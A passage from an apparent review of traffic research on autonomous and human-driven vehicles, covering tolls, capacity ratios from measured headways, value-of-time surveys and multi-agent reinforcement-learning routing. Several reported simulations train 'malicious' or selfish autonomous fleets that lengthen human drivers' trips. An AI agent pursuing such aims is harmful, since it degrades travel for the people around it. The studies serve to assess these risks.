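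The advantage is less certain than the averages suggest. Across repeated runs with random demand, the 95% range was 7.7 to 10.9 minutes under this policy and 8.5 to 14.1 minutes with a free lane, so the ranges overlap.

Reserving the lane did far more harm than any toll. The two ordinary lanes jammed, and autonomous vehicles had to use them to enter and leave the highway, so their trips also took longer than when they shared all three lanes. A reserved lane could work better with more autonomous vehicles on the road. Ng and Mahmassani cite earlier simulations by Talebpour and colleagues in which a reserved lane helped only when a fairly high share of vehicles were autonomous, and worked best when those vehicles could also use the other lanes.

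The best toll also depends on the share of vehicles that are autonomous. When that share was only 10%, it was better to charge autonomous vehicles carrying one person too. At most of the other shares tested, free access for all autonomous vehicles worked best.

Ng and Mahmassani also estimate how much other travellers gain if a carpool already using the special lane switches to an autonomous vehicle. The autonomous vehicle takes up less room, so other vehicles can move over from the jammed ordinary lanes. For a busy lane with a 40% autonomous share, they value the time saved at $23 a trip, or $11,550 a year if the carpool commutes daily, and suggest that this gain could justify a subsidy. The estimate assumes the ordinary lanes are jammed on every trip, so it would be much lower on a quieter road.

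This highway has no alternative route. *Optimal toll design problems under mixed traffic flow* considers the same kind of lane, which is free for autonomous vehicles but tolled for human drivers, in a network where travellers choose their routes and higher costs reduce demand.

### Fleets that look for customers

Taxi drivers have to choose where to look for their next customer and which way to drive. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) computes an equilibrium in which the human or automated drivers of 20,000 vehicles decide which orders to accept and which roads to take. It uses the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case with 24 junctions and 76 roads, and charges each vehicle $2 to enter the centre.

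The model predicted toll revenue of $50,500. A version in which drivers ignored congestion when making their choices predicted $47,600, about 6% less. Drivers who ignore congestion go around the centre to avoid the fee, while those who expect the roads outside to fill up are more willing to pay it. An authority that forecasts revenue from today's travel times could underestimate it for the same reason.

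The computation includes only one class of vehicle and no other traffic, and Gao and colleagues report no change in delay. Because there can be multiple equilibria, they started each calculation from three random traffic patterns and kept the equilibrium with the highest profit, so the revenue figure may not describe the others. Computing a single equilibrium took 35 minutes on a laptop. For a Chicago network with 933 junctions, it took about 22 hours on a workstation, so searching for the full range of outcomes would be slow.

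Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, model companies that run mixed fleets of autonomous and human-driven taxis alongside people driving their own cars. In their model, an autonomous taxi takes the quickest route to pick up a customer. Once the customer is on board, the company may send it on a route that takes up to a set multiple of the quickest time. Human taxi drivers may wander on the way to a pickup but take the quickest route with a passenger. Hou and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the model's functions are continuous. If companies behave this way, an authority would need to know both a vehicle's class and whether it is carrying a passenger to predict how it will respond to a toll.

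### Vehicles that learn their routes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually favours those that score well. In routing experiments, the action is a route and the score depends on travel time. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes software that a research group in Kraków built for such experiments. The software feeds each day's route choices into SUMO, an open-source simulator that tracks every vehicle through the streets, and returns the travel times.

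At first, all the simulated drivers are human. They choose routes from experience, with some randomness, and their choices settle over many days. The software then replaces some of them with autonomous vehicles that make the same trips at the same departure times and drive the same way. Both classes therefore take up equal room (µ = 1), and any change in travel time comes from route choice alone.

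If everyone started in a Wardrop equilibrium, selfish autonomous vehicles would have nothing to gain. But simulated human drivers sometimes pick slower routes, so a vehicle that chooses more consistently can beat them. It may also have better information, such as how earlier vehicles fared that day. The gains of autonomous vehicles in these studies therefore depend partly on how imperfect the simulated human drivers are.

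In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on maps of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins, France, with 523. Each vehicle has four possible routes. After 300 simulated days of human driving, some vehicles become autonomous and learn for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. What they have learned is then tested over another 100 days.

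A selfish vehicle's score counts only its own travel time. The alternative score adds a tenth of the delay that the vehicle causes others. The program measures that delay by rerunning the day without the vehicle and comparing everyone else's travel times. The table shows results for Ingolstadt when 40% of vehicles are autonomous, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The baseline is travel time before any vehicle became autonomous.

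| Weight on delay caused to others | Human drivers | Autonomous vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.66% slower | 3.74% faster | 0.50% faster |
| 0.1 | 1.06% slower | 3.79% faster | 0.88% faster |

On a 20-minute trip, a human driver loses about 20 seconds when the autonomous vehicles are selfish and about 13 when they use the broader score. This improvement is several times the standard deviation between runs, which was under 0.2 percentage points. Psarou and colleagues also report that autonomous vehicles do better when they consider others. That gain is only 0.05 points, while results for autonomous vehicles varied between runs by about 0.7, so it is safer to conclude that considering others did not make them worse off on average.

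Provins showed the same pattern. Human drivers lost time to selfish vehicles, and a weight of 0.1 reduced the loss.

More concern for others did not keep helping. In Ingolstadt, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 points but worsened it for autonomous vehicles by 1.3, and total travel time was slightly longer than with selfish vehicles. The compromise weights in the theory were above 0.2, but the theory assumed that vehicles always find their best route, whereas here they have to learn it. Removing one vehicle slightly changes the trips of many others, so the measured delay may be noisy, and a large weight could make it harder for a vehicle to learn from its score.

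The measurement is also slow, since covering 414 autonomous vehicles over 10,000 days takes 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the broader score only to the vehicles whose choices affected total travel time most. Giving it to 40% of the autonomous vehicles kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and cut the extra computing by about 40%.

Vehicles that consider others can end up worse off, so it is unclear who would volunteer. When only the most influential 10% considered others, their trips became 0.18% slower than before automation, while those of the selfish autonomous vehicles became 4.21% faster. Part of this gap may come from differences between the two groups' trips. When the program picked the 10% at random, their trips became 3.45% faster and those of the rest became 3.78% faster, which suggests that a typical vehicle would lose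 little by considering others.

The human drivers in this study stop learning on day 301. After that, they choose routes out of old habit, even if those routes have become slower. Real drivers would react, so the 1.7% loss is an estimate for drivers who do not adapt.

### Fleets with selfish, social and malicious aims

An earlier experiment did let human drivers adapt. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, and replaced 377 of them with autonomous vehicles. The remaining human drivers kept their old habits for 3,000 days while the autonomous vehicles learned, and then both groups learned together for another 2,000 days. The researchers tested six aims for the fleet, with three runs of each. The table shows changes in average travel time from the all-human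 baseline.

| What each autonomous vehicle tries to do | Autonomous vehicles | Human drivers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and the fleet's (collaborative) | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip, lengthen human drivers' (competitive) | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
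| Shorten everyone's trip (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four aims led to almost the same traffic. In each case, autonomous vehicles filled the best routes and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Human drivers lost 0.7% on average, but they gained on some pairs of origins and destinations.

The altruistic fleet in Csömör made traffic worse overall, although it was meant to improve it. Traffic also worsened in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, but much less, and because human drivers changed routes. In Csömör, it is more likely that the fleet failed to learn. Each vehicle's score was the average travel time of all vehicles that left within five minutes of it, and one vehicle's choice barely changes that average. The Ingolstadt experiment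 reduces this problem by isolating the delay that each vehicle causes.

Malicious vehicles in Csömör lengthened human trips by 5%, but their own by 36%. They sent more traffic onto a long route that has priority at a busy junction, which may have delayed vehicles queuing on the other roads. A company carrying passengers would have little reason to copy them. But in an example from the *RouteRL* paper, 40 malicious vehicles among 100 drivers in part of Cologne slowed human drivers and also shortened their own trips. On a Manhattan network in the same paper, autonomous vehicles were quicker than human drivers under every aim tested, but their advantage shrank as their share grew from 12.5% to 20%.

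### When learning does not settle

Vehicles that learn their routes may not find an equilibrium, even when a theorem proves that one exists. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tests this on two roads. Traffic on the shorter road has to give way to traffic on the longer one where they meet. With 22 human drivers, there are two equilibria. The average trip takes 53 seconds in the one where everyone takes the shorter road and 66 seconds in the one where everyone takes the longer road.

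A single autonomous vehicle quickly learned to take the same road as most other vehicles, whichever standard algorithm it used. With ten learning at once, five of the seven algorithms failed to settle in 8,000 simulated days, and the vehicles kept splitting between the roads almost at random. In those cases, when the simulation started from the better equilibrium, the average trip for all vehicles took 67 to 72 seconds. For some algorithms, problems began with only three to five autonomous vehicles, because each was learning about traffic that the others kept changing.

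The two algorithms that did settle, IPPO and MAPPO, brought the average back to 57 and 54 seconds. But when human drivers could also switch roads, with a 10% probability, both algorithms drew traffic towards the worse equilibrium. Autonomous vehicles then averaged about 65 seconds and human drivers 74 and 78 seconds, which left the human drivers worse off than if they had kept to their usual roads.

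Psarou and colleagues conclude that such learning could harm real traffic. The experiment supports a warning about untested algorithms but is weaker evidence about vehicles that use ordinary navigation. The vehicles in the experiment begin with no knowledge and all explore together, whereas an operator could start from the quickest known routes and limit exploration. Psarou and colleagues reply that training in a simulator first would not solve the problem, because no existing simulator reproduces human route choice well enough. Real networks are also much larger. They cite an estimate of as many as 10^40 feasible routes for a trip, while the experiments described here offer each vehicle two, three or four.

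### How the sizes compare with the worst cases

On the Nguyen network, total travel time without central routing was 1.08 times the total with full central routing. Under the Bureau of Public Roads' formula, this ratio can be at most 2.15 for a single class of vehicles. With the reaction times assumed in Melbourne, the direct bound of Lazar and colleagues allows about 3.6. The comparison is rough because the simulator models queues instead of using the Bureau's formula, and its central agency only approximates the delay that each vehicle causes. The true optimum could therefore be somewhat below 170 hours.

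On the two roads with a priority rule, travel takes 1.24 times as long in the worse equilibrium as in the better one. This gap is larger than in the city simulations but far below the ratios in the theory's worst examples, which leave out free-flow time.

The reserved lane is the exception, making average travel time 2.6 times as long as when the lane was open to all vehicles, because the other lanes jammed. The finite bounds do not cover jammed roads, so they would not have ruled this out. A planner who relied on the small effects in Ingolstadt or Csömör could therefore underestimate the risk on a road already close to jamming.

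Whether autonomous vehicles increase or reduce road capacity can also depend on an assumption about how they drive. In the Melbourne simulation, an autonomous vehicle needs a quarter less road than a human-driven one because it is given a reaction time of 1 second. If it kept the distance needed for a 2-second reaction time, it would take up about 40 metres at 60 kilometres an hour, a quarter more than a human-driven vehicle. Adding autonomous vehicles would then reduce the capacity of the streets.

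## Measured following distances: do autonomous vehicles take less road?

Most of the theory assumes that an autonomous vehicle takes up no more road than a human-driven one, so that µ is at most 1. Lazar and colleagues cite a possible threefold increase in capacity to show how large the saving could be. That figure comes from a calculation about traffic lights that assumes all the cars communicate by radio. In measurements of cars that people can buy or ride in, µ is below 1 in some cases and above 1 in others.

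### Where the threefold figure comes from

*Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (Lioris, Pedarsani and colleagues, 2015) calculates how many cars could cross a junction in a platoon, a closely spaced line of vehicles moving at the same speed. If 0.75 seconds pass between one front bumper and the next, a lane can carry 3,600/0.75 = 4,800 vehicles per hour of green light. That is about 2.5 times the usual planning figure in the United States, 1,900.

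A slower platoon in the same paper reaches 3,960 vehicles an hour. That is about twice the planning figure and about three times the 1,272 vehicles an hour that Lioris and colleagues calculated for a queue in Santa Clarita, California. They based their rate on five cars during one green light and included the 3.5 seconds the first driver took to start moving.

Using queuing models and a simulation of 16 junctions, Lioris and colleagues find that a street network could carry two or three times as much traffic, with no increase in delay, if every junction let vehicles through two or three times as fast. But they assume the faster rate, so the result is not evidence that cars can achieve it. They rely on small trials for that evidence, such as one in which a four-car platoon drove at 55 miles (89 kilometres) an hour with gaps of 0.6 seconds.

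The gain shrinks quickly when some drivers are human. In one of their examples, it falls from 2.67 to 1.67 when people drive two of the twelve cars in a queue. The gain also applies only at junctions. Lioris and colleagues point out that driving closer together between junctions would not let a city network carry more traffic, because the junctions are the bottleneck. The routing models in this theory, however, apply the saving along the whole road.

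### From headways to the capacity ratio

If all vehicles have the same length, then

µ = (vehicle length + speed × autonomous headway) / (vehicle length + speed × human headway),

where the headway is the time gap behind the vehicle in front. In the earlier example, with 5-metre vehicles and a human headway of 1.5 seconds, an autonomous headway of 0.5 seconds gave a µ of 0.4 at 30 metres a second and 0.5 at 10. If the autonomous headway is 2 seconds instead, µ is 65/50 = 1.3 at the higher speed and 25/20 = 1.25 at the lower one.

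Many researchers measure the time from front bumper to front bumper, which already includes the vehicle's length. In that case, µ is the autonomous time divided by the human time. The four-car platoon's gap of 0.6 seconds is 0.8 seconds by this measure, so mixing the two measures can make one class seem to follow more closely than it does.

These differences change travel times on a busy road. On the earlier 10-minute road, a trip takes 11.5 minutes when human-driven traffic is at capacity. If the same number of vehicles were all autonomous, the trip would take 10.4 minutes with µ = 0.7 and 14.3 minutes with µ = 1.3.

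### Cars with adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap behind the vehicle in front while a human driver supervises. It is only partial automation, but it is common enough that researchers can test it on ordinary cars.

Shi and Li (2021), in *Constructing a fundamental diagram for traffic flow with automated vehicles*, drove two Lincoln MKZs behind a lead car on a Florida road late at night. They ran 240 tests at 25 to 55 miles an hour, using each of the four gap settings. For comparison, they used helicopter video of human drivers on a Florida interstate, where they estimated a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane.

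| Gap setting | Estimated capacity with cruise control (vehicles an hour) | µ from these capacities | µ at a common speed of 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 2,900 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1,850 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| 4 (longest) | 1,500 | 1.33 | 1.42 |

The last column corrects for a difference in speed. Shi and Li's fitted lines imply that human-driven traffic reaches its capacity at about 70 kilometres an hour, and cruise-control traffic at 80 to 95. At a common speed, the second setting saves almost no room. Shi and Li also analysed another team's tests of a different car and found capacities of 2,550 for its short setting and 1,480 for its long one, though the fit was poor.

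So the same car can take up less or more road than a human-driven one, depending on the gap setting its driver chooses. Shi and Li suggest encouraging short settings at peak times, but short gaps can make traffic less steady. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of such experiments, reports that with short settings a small change in speed tends to grow as it passes back along a line of cars, while longer gaps help it die out. Some of the capacity measured at steady speed could therefore be lost in real traffic.

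Electric cars may do better because they brake and accelerate with less lag. Lapardhaja, Yagantekin and colleagues, in *Unlocking Potential Capacity Benefits of Electric Vehicles (EVs) with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested a Hyundai Ioniq 5 and two other electric models behind a petrol car on quiet rural roads in California. The shortest time between front bumpers was 1.23 seconds, equivalent to about 2,930 vehicles an hour. Relative to Shi and Li's human drivers, µ is about 0.68. Lapardhaja and colleagues report that this capacity persisted when speeds fluctuated and queues formed, but each test involved only one following car.

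In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in European tests. Under cruise control, electric cars reached their full speed at a gap of about 6 metres, and combustion-engine cars at 15 metres. These figures are better read as a ranking than as usable headways, since a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 6 metres in less than half a second. They also don't provide a value for µ, because the tests compared two kinds of automated car.

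Radio links between cars allow closer following. A report for Caltrans, California's transport department, describes tests at Nissan's proving ground in Arizona in which linked cars could use gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, while ordinary cruise control used 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. With 5-metre cars at 30 metres a second and a human headway of 1.5 seconds, µ would be 0.46 to 0.76 for linked cars and 0.76 to 1.42 for cars on ordinary cruise control. A linked car can keep its shortest gap only behind another linked car, as in the second capacity model, so the saving would be small while linked cars were rare.

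### Robotaxis

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, used driving data that the robotaxi company Waymo began to publish in 2019. They compared 196 cases of a Waymo car following a human driver with 1,032 cases of one human driver following another, mostly on city streets. The curves they fitted imply a median headway of 3.5 seconds for the Waymo cars and 2.7 seconds for human drivers, which makes µ about 1.3. If those times leave out the vehicle's length, µ is 1.25 at 10 metres a second. Stationary Waymo cars also took up more road, at 10.0 metres for the car and its gap, compared with 7.9 metres for human-driven cars.

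These headways do not measure capacity. A human headway of 2.7 seconds corresponds to only about 1,300 vehicles an hour, so many of the drivers were probably following less closely than they would in heavy traffic. The difference between the classes also shrank at higher speeds.

The software has changed since then. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023. When a queue moved off at a green light, the robotaxis crossed about 2 seconds after the car in front. That was quicker than any robotaxi in a related Waymo dataset, which mostly reflects software from before 2021. In an earlier study they cite, human drivers averaged 2.3 seconds for the second car in a queue and 1.9 for the sixth. The implied µ is between about 0.9 and 1.1, but this estimate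 is based on only seven robotaxis.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that Waymo smooths its published data, which can hide sudden movements. Times at green lights were longer in the smoothed data for human drivers too, so the ratio between the times for autonomous and human-driven vehicles may be more reliable than the times themselves.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers on a different kind of road would be misleading. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) found longer average headways in data from two autonomous-vehicle developers, Waymo and Lyft, than on freeways. But headways were also longer than on freeways in a dataset of human drivers in stop-and-go conditions.

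Some driving software is far more cautious. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source program, in 120 runs behind another vehicle. It passed because it never hit the vehicle in front. Its median headway was 8.5 seconds, while the assessment's upper limit for a normal headway is 2.2 seconds. At 10 metres a second, and with a human headway of 1.5 seconds, µ would be about 4.5. A vehicle can therefore pass this kind of safety test while using several times as much road as a human driver.

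### What following distances leave out

An autonomous vehicle can improve traffic without following closely. In dense traffic, slight braking by one driver can grow into a wave of stopping and starting among the cars behind. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes trials with up to 22 cars on a circular track, one of them automated. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a stable wave formed after about 90 seconds of human driving. The automated car smoothed it out, and the wave returned when a person took over again. In one run, however, the automated car caused a new wave by trying to drive faster than the traffic around it.

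These trials give no useful value of µ. The number of cars and the length of the track are fixed, so the average spacing cannot change even if traffic improves. A long gap may let a car absorb a wave instead of passing it on, but it also raises µ.

Researchers later used 100 automated vehicles to try to smooth stop-and-go waves on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single automated vehicle in one of four lanes made the speeds of the surrounding traffic more even. Stop-and-go waves are common on that road, and they appear throughout the nine weeks of weekday-morning recordings from 2024 used in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026).

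Human drivers may also behave differently around autonomous vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites several studies in which people followed autonomous vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. Hu and colleagues found no clear difference in moving traffic, but human drivers who stopped behind a Waymo car took up 6.7 metres instead of 7.9. As long as robotaxis are rare, almost every one has a human driver behind it. If we credit the robotaxi with the 1.2 metres that this driver saves, its µ in a stationary queue falls from 1.27 to 1.12.

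In heavy traffic, the software may not control the gap for long. The American motoring organisation AAA tested driver-assistance systems in traffic jams in *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025). The systems responded inadequately to a car cutting in once every 8.6 miles on average, and the human driver intervened in about 90% of these cases. Headways measured behind a single lead car on an empty road do not reflect these cut-ins and interventions.

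Caution at junctions can cause delays that headways do not measure. Hu and colleagues excluded cases affected by traffic signals, stop signs or lane changes, but they found that Waymo cars took 2.4 seconds on average to respond to a change in the traffic ahead, compared with 1.8 seconds for human drivers. An autonomous vehicle that always gives way may also wait a long time to turn, because other road users learn that they can safely go first. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* attributes this argument to Millard-Ball, who predicted that such behaviour would become widespread.

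Robotaxis also stop to pick up passengers. Suppose a lane can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour and has 900 on it. If a robotaxi blocks it for one minute and nobody can pass, 15 vehicles queue up and the queue takes another minute to clear. The delayed vehicles lose about 15 minutes in total. The loss depends on where and how often robotaxis stop, so a single µ for each road cannot represent it. Human taxi drivers cause the same delay when they stop in a lane, so it is fair to compare robotaxis with human-driven taxis.

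### What changes in the theory if µ is above 1

If µ is above 1 on every road, we can swap the names of the two classes and use 1/µ instead. An equilibrium still exists, and delays are still unique if µ is the same everywhere. The bounds on the price of anarchy also hold, even if each class takes more room on some roads. With µ = 1.3 everywhere, the direct bound is 1.48 for affine delay and about 3.3 for fourth-power delay.

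The guarantees about automation reverse when µ is above 1. Automation can then never reduce total delay if all travellers share an origin and destination, roads carry no charges, and µ is the same on every road. On parallel roads without charges, mixed traffic can never be quicker than all-human traffic if µ is at least 1 on every road, even if it varies between them.

With several origins and destinations, vehicles that take more room can still reduce total delay if they happen to divert other traffic from a busy road. In the earlier three-town network, suppose the 17 vehicles travelling from A to B become autonomous and each takes up 18% more room. The road from A to B slows down, so traffic from A to C stops using it and no longer adds to the traffic on the busy road from B to C. Total delay falls slightly, from 10,676 to 10,640.

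The limit on how much harm automation can do becomes weaker. The earlier proof relied on a planner being able to keep every vehicle on its old route without slowing any road. If autonomous vehicles take up to k times as much room, that routing can be up to k^σ times slower, so the limit k^σ/(1 − ξ) must be multiplied by another k^σ.

Marginal-cost tolls work as before, but autonomous vehicles should now pay more than human-driven ones. If µ is 1.3, an autonomous vehicle should pay a toll worth 26 minutes where a human driver pays one worth 20. The free access for autonomous vehicles in the Melbourne and managed-lane simulations would then favour the class that takes up more road.

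If µ is below 1 on motorways and above 1 on city streets, autonomous vehicles should pay less than human drivers on motorways and more on city streets. Total delay may then differ between equilibria, but the measured ratios for cruise control and robotaxis suggest that it differs less than in the theory's examples with k = 3. On the mirror-image roads with k = 1.4, the worst equilibrium has 1.4 times the total delay of the best, even with no free-flow time.

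Charging cars with adaptive cruise control the right amount would be difficult. A camera can identify a car's model but not its gap setting, and the Lincoln's µ ranged from 0.76 to 1.42 across its four settings at the same speed.

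## How travellers and fleets respond to time and money: surveys, trials and road charges in force

Following distance determines how much road space a vehicle uses. Its route also depends on money, and a given toll is equivalent to more minutes of travel when the people on board value their time less. To find out how this trade-off differs between human-driven and autonomous vehicles, researchers have surveyed travellers, provided households with chauffeurs to simulate having a self-driving car, and had people choose routes alongside automated players. New York already charges private cars, taxis and app-hired cars different amounts to use the same streets.

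### The value of a minute in a self-driving car

Researchers usually use choice experiments to estimate how much people would pay to save an hour of travel. A respondent might choose between a 20-minute trip for $8 and a 30-minute trip for $5, and the estimate comes from many such choices. When one of the trips is in a self-driving car, most respondents have to imagine the ride.

Huda, Currie and Kamruzzaman (2023), in *Understanding the value of autonomous vehicles*, combined 24 studies and converted their estimates to Australian dollars. The last column of the table shows the equivalent in minutes of a toll of A$5, based on these estimates.

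| Vehicle | Average value of time (A$ an hour) | A$5 toll in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional car | 17.3 | 17 |
| Private autonomous vehicle | 12.1 | 25 |
| Shared autonomous vehicle | 19.4 | 15 |

A uniform toll would therefore weigh more on people in their own autonomous vehicles than on human drivers, and slightly less on people in shared ones. In the earlier two-road example, where autonomous vehicles take up half as much room as human-driven ones, such a toll raises total delay if the autonomous vehicles are privately owned and lowers it if they are shared. But if shared vehicles take up 1.3 times as much room as human-driven ones, as the older Waymo data suggest, the toll would raise total delay with them too, because the vehicles that need more room would get the quicker road.

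Values vary widely around these averages. *Measuring the relative impact of factors influencing autonomous vehicle value of travel time* (Huda, Currie and Kamruzzaman, 2024), a follow-up analysis of 24 studies, found that people with high incomes would pay A$8 more than people with low incomes to save an hour in an autonomous vehicle, and city residents would pay A$6.5 more than rural ones. Both differences are larger than the A$5.2 gap between conventional cars and private autonomous ones, so who buys the vehicles first could affect the value of travel time more than automation does.

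The wording of the question also matters a great deal. *Would being driven by others affect the value of travel time?* (2019) asked people to choose between driving and a ride-hailing service. The value of travel time was 13% lower when being driven than when driving. It fell to about half that of driving when the question mentioned that passengers could do other things on the way, but was 15% above that of driving when the question described the service as driverless. For somebody who values an hour of driving at $20, a $5 toll would be equivalent to 30 minutes of travel with the mention of other activities and 13 minutes with the driverless description.

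Some researchers doubt that automation will reduce the value of time. Krueger and Rashidi (2019), in *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences*, had 512 Sydney commuters choose among combinations of a home and a way of getting to work, and found no reason to expect a change. They warn that using hypothetical choices may have affected this result. *Reduced value of time for autonomous vehicle users* argues that the value could stay the same or rise, and recommends that planners work with several scenarios until there is enough field data to choose between them.

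Öztürker, Nordhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Use of travel time in a shared automated vehicle*, tried to make the experience of automated travel more familiar to participants. In the Dutch city of Delft, 104 people took two rides in a vehicle that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. They worked on one ride and relaxed on the other, and answered a choice survey before and after the rides. When the researchers revealed the hidden driver, 74% said they had believed the vehicle was automated.

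Before the rides, participants valued saving an hour of travel at €17.0 in a shared automated vehicle and €13.0 in a conventional car. Afterwards, the figure for the automated vehicle was €14.4 if they could work on the way, still above the original figure for the car. But for the roughly half of participants who had concentrated fully on both their work and their leisure activity, the value of saving an hour of driving rose to €17.3, meaning they minded driving more than before.

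The gap between €17.0 and €13.0 comes mostly from how people weigh money. In the estimated model, a minute in the automated vehicle bothers them about as much as a minute in a car, but a euro spent on the automated ride bothers them about a quarter less than a euro spent on driving. Using the €17.0 to convert a road toll into minutes therefore assumes that passengers would mind the toll as little as they mind the fare, though they were not asked about this.

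Most of these surveys also cover people's choice of vehicle, but the routing models need data on their choice of road. *The Green Choice* (2019) comes closer to providing this. Each participant answered 40 questions about four roads and the option of walking, and the paper used the answers to set prices for users of an autonomous service. In simulations, these prices reduced travel time below that of the best equilibrium with selfish drivers, even with almost all the demand served. However, the simulations assumed a headway of 1 second for autonomous cars and 2 seconds for human drivers, a much larger reduction than anyone has measured for robotaxis.

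In San Francisco, people now choose between driverless and conventional ride-hailing with their own money. *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026) reports that Waymo's fares were 12.7% above Uber's and 27.3% above Lyft's, based on data from nearly 100,000 rides in late 2025. In June 2025 the premium over conventional ride-hailing had been 30% to 40%. Some riders will therefore pay extra for a driverless car, but they may be paying for privacy or novelty, and the premium alone does not measure how much they value travel time.

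### Households with a chauffeur

How much more people would travel if the car drove itself is difficult to measure with surveys. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* introduced a way to observe this by giving each household 60 hours of free chauffeur service to use within a week. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, repeated the trial with 43 households around Sacramento, California. Most had the chauffeur for one week and nine for two weeks, and the researchers also tracked their travel in the weeks before and after.

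With a chauffeur, households made 25% more trips, and on 85% of the additional trips the chauffeur was alone in the car. The distance driven rose by 60%, and over half of the increase came from these trips without passengers. Households sent the car on errands, or sent it home to avoid paying for parking. Trips by public transport fell by 70% and cycling by 38%. Distance driven rose most among retired people, by 121%. Several older and disabled participants said the service had greatly improved their lives.

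Most of the theory holds the number of vehicles fixed. If owners of autonomous vehicles drove 60% further, spread evenly over the roads they already use, each vehicle would have to take up at most 1/1.6, or about 0.63, of the road space of a human-driven vehicle to keep the weighted flow from rising. The ratio is higher than this both in the Melbourne simulation (0.74) and at the Lincoln's shortest cruise-control setting.

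An empty autonomous car has no passengers to lose time, so its owner has little reason to pay for a quicker road. If the owner values the empty car's time at $2 an hour, and we ignore running costs, a detour of up to 30 minutes would be worth taking to avoid a $1 toll. With a passenger who values time at $20 an hour, the limit would be 3 minutes.

The 60% is a rough guide. A chauffeur can collect a parcel or carry in the shopping, which a self-driving car cannot, and a household that has the service for one week may save up trips for it. But a week is too short for people to move house or sell their second car. Harb and colleagues discuss biases in both directions and do not conclude which is larger. Human chauffeurs did the driving, so the trial does not show how self-driving software would choose roads.

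### People and automated players on the same two roads

A laboratory game can show how people choose routes when software is choosing too. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had groups of 20 players choose between two identical roads 40 times. Each road took 20 minutes plus 4 for every player on it, so an even split gave everybody 60 minutes. People earned larger bonuses for shorter travel times.

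The automated players were copies of a small OpenAI language model. Before each choice, all players saw a message that named the road with less traffic the day before and warned that many drivers might switch to it. The researchers told the human players that some players were automated, but not how many. The table gives average travel times in minutes.

| Automated players out of 20 | People | Automated players | Everyone |
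|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

The language models acted as if the warning were true and almost never chose the emptier road. People learned to use that road, and in groups with 15 automated players they chose it 62% of the time at the start and 95% in the last ten rounds. If all 15 automated players take one road, it takes 80 minutes, and the five people do best by all taking the other, which then takes 40. People came close to this without knowing whom they were playing against. Afterwards, they guessed that about two-thirds of the players were automated, whether the true share was a quarter or three-quarters.

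The human drivers in the Ingolstadt simulations could not adapt like this. If real drivers learn as quickly as these players did, they would probably lose less time to autonomous vehicles than the simulated drivers did.

The game is much weaker evidence about autonomous vehicles themselves, because any navigation program that compared travel times would have taken the emptier road. In groups of 50 language models, removing the warning cut the average trip from 95 minutes to 64, and for two other companies' models the warning added only 3 to 5 minutes. A newer OpenAI model at its default setting crowded onto one road even without the warning, so the problem is not confined to one outdated model. The outcome is also not an equilibrium in the sense used here, because when 47 of the 50 players were on the same road, any one of those 47 could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching.

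There were no tolls, and both kinds of player took up the same amount of road space. Each player also added 4 minutes to the travel time on a road, whereas in the theory a single traveller has no noticeable effect. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) gets closer to the theory by placing one participant at a time among many simulated travellers and recommending a route to each participant.

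### New York's congestion charge

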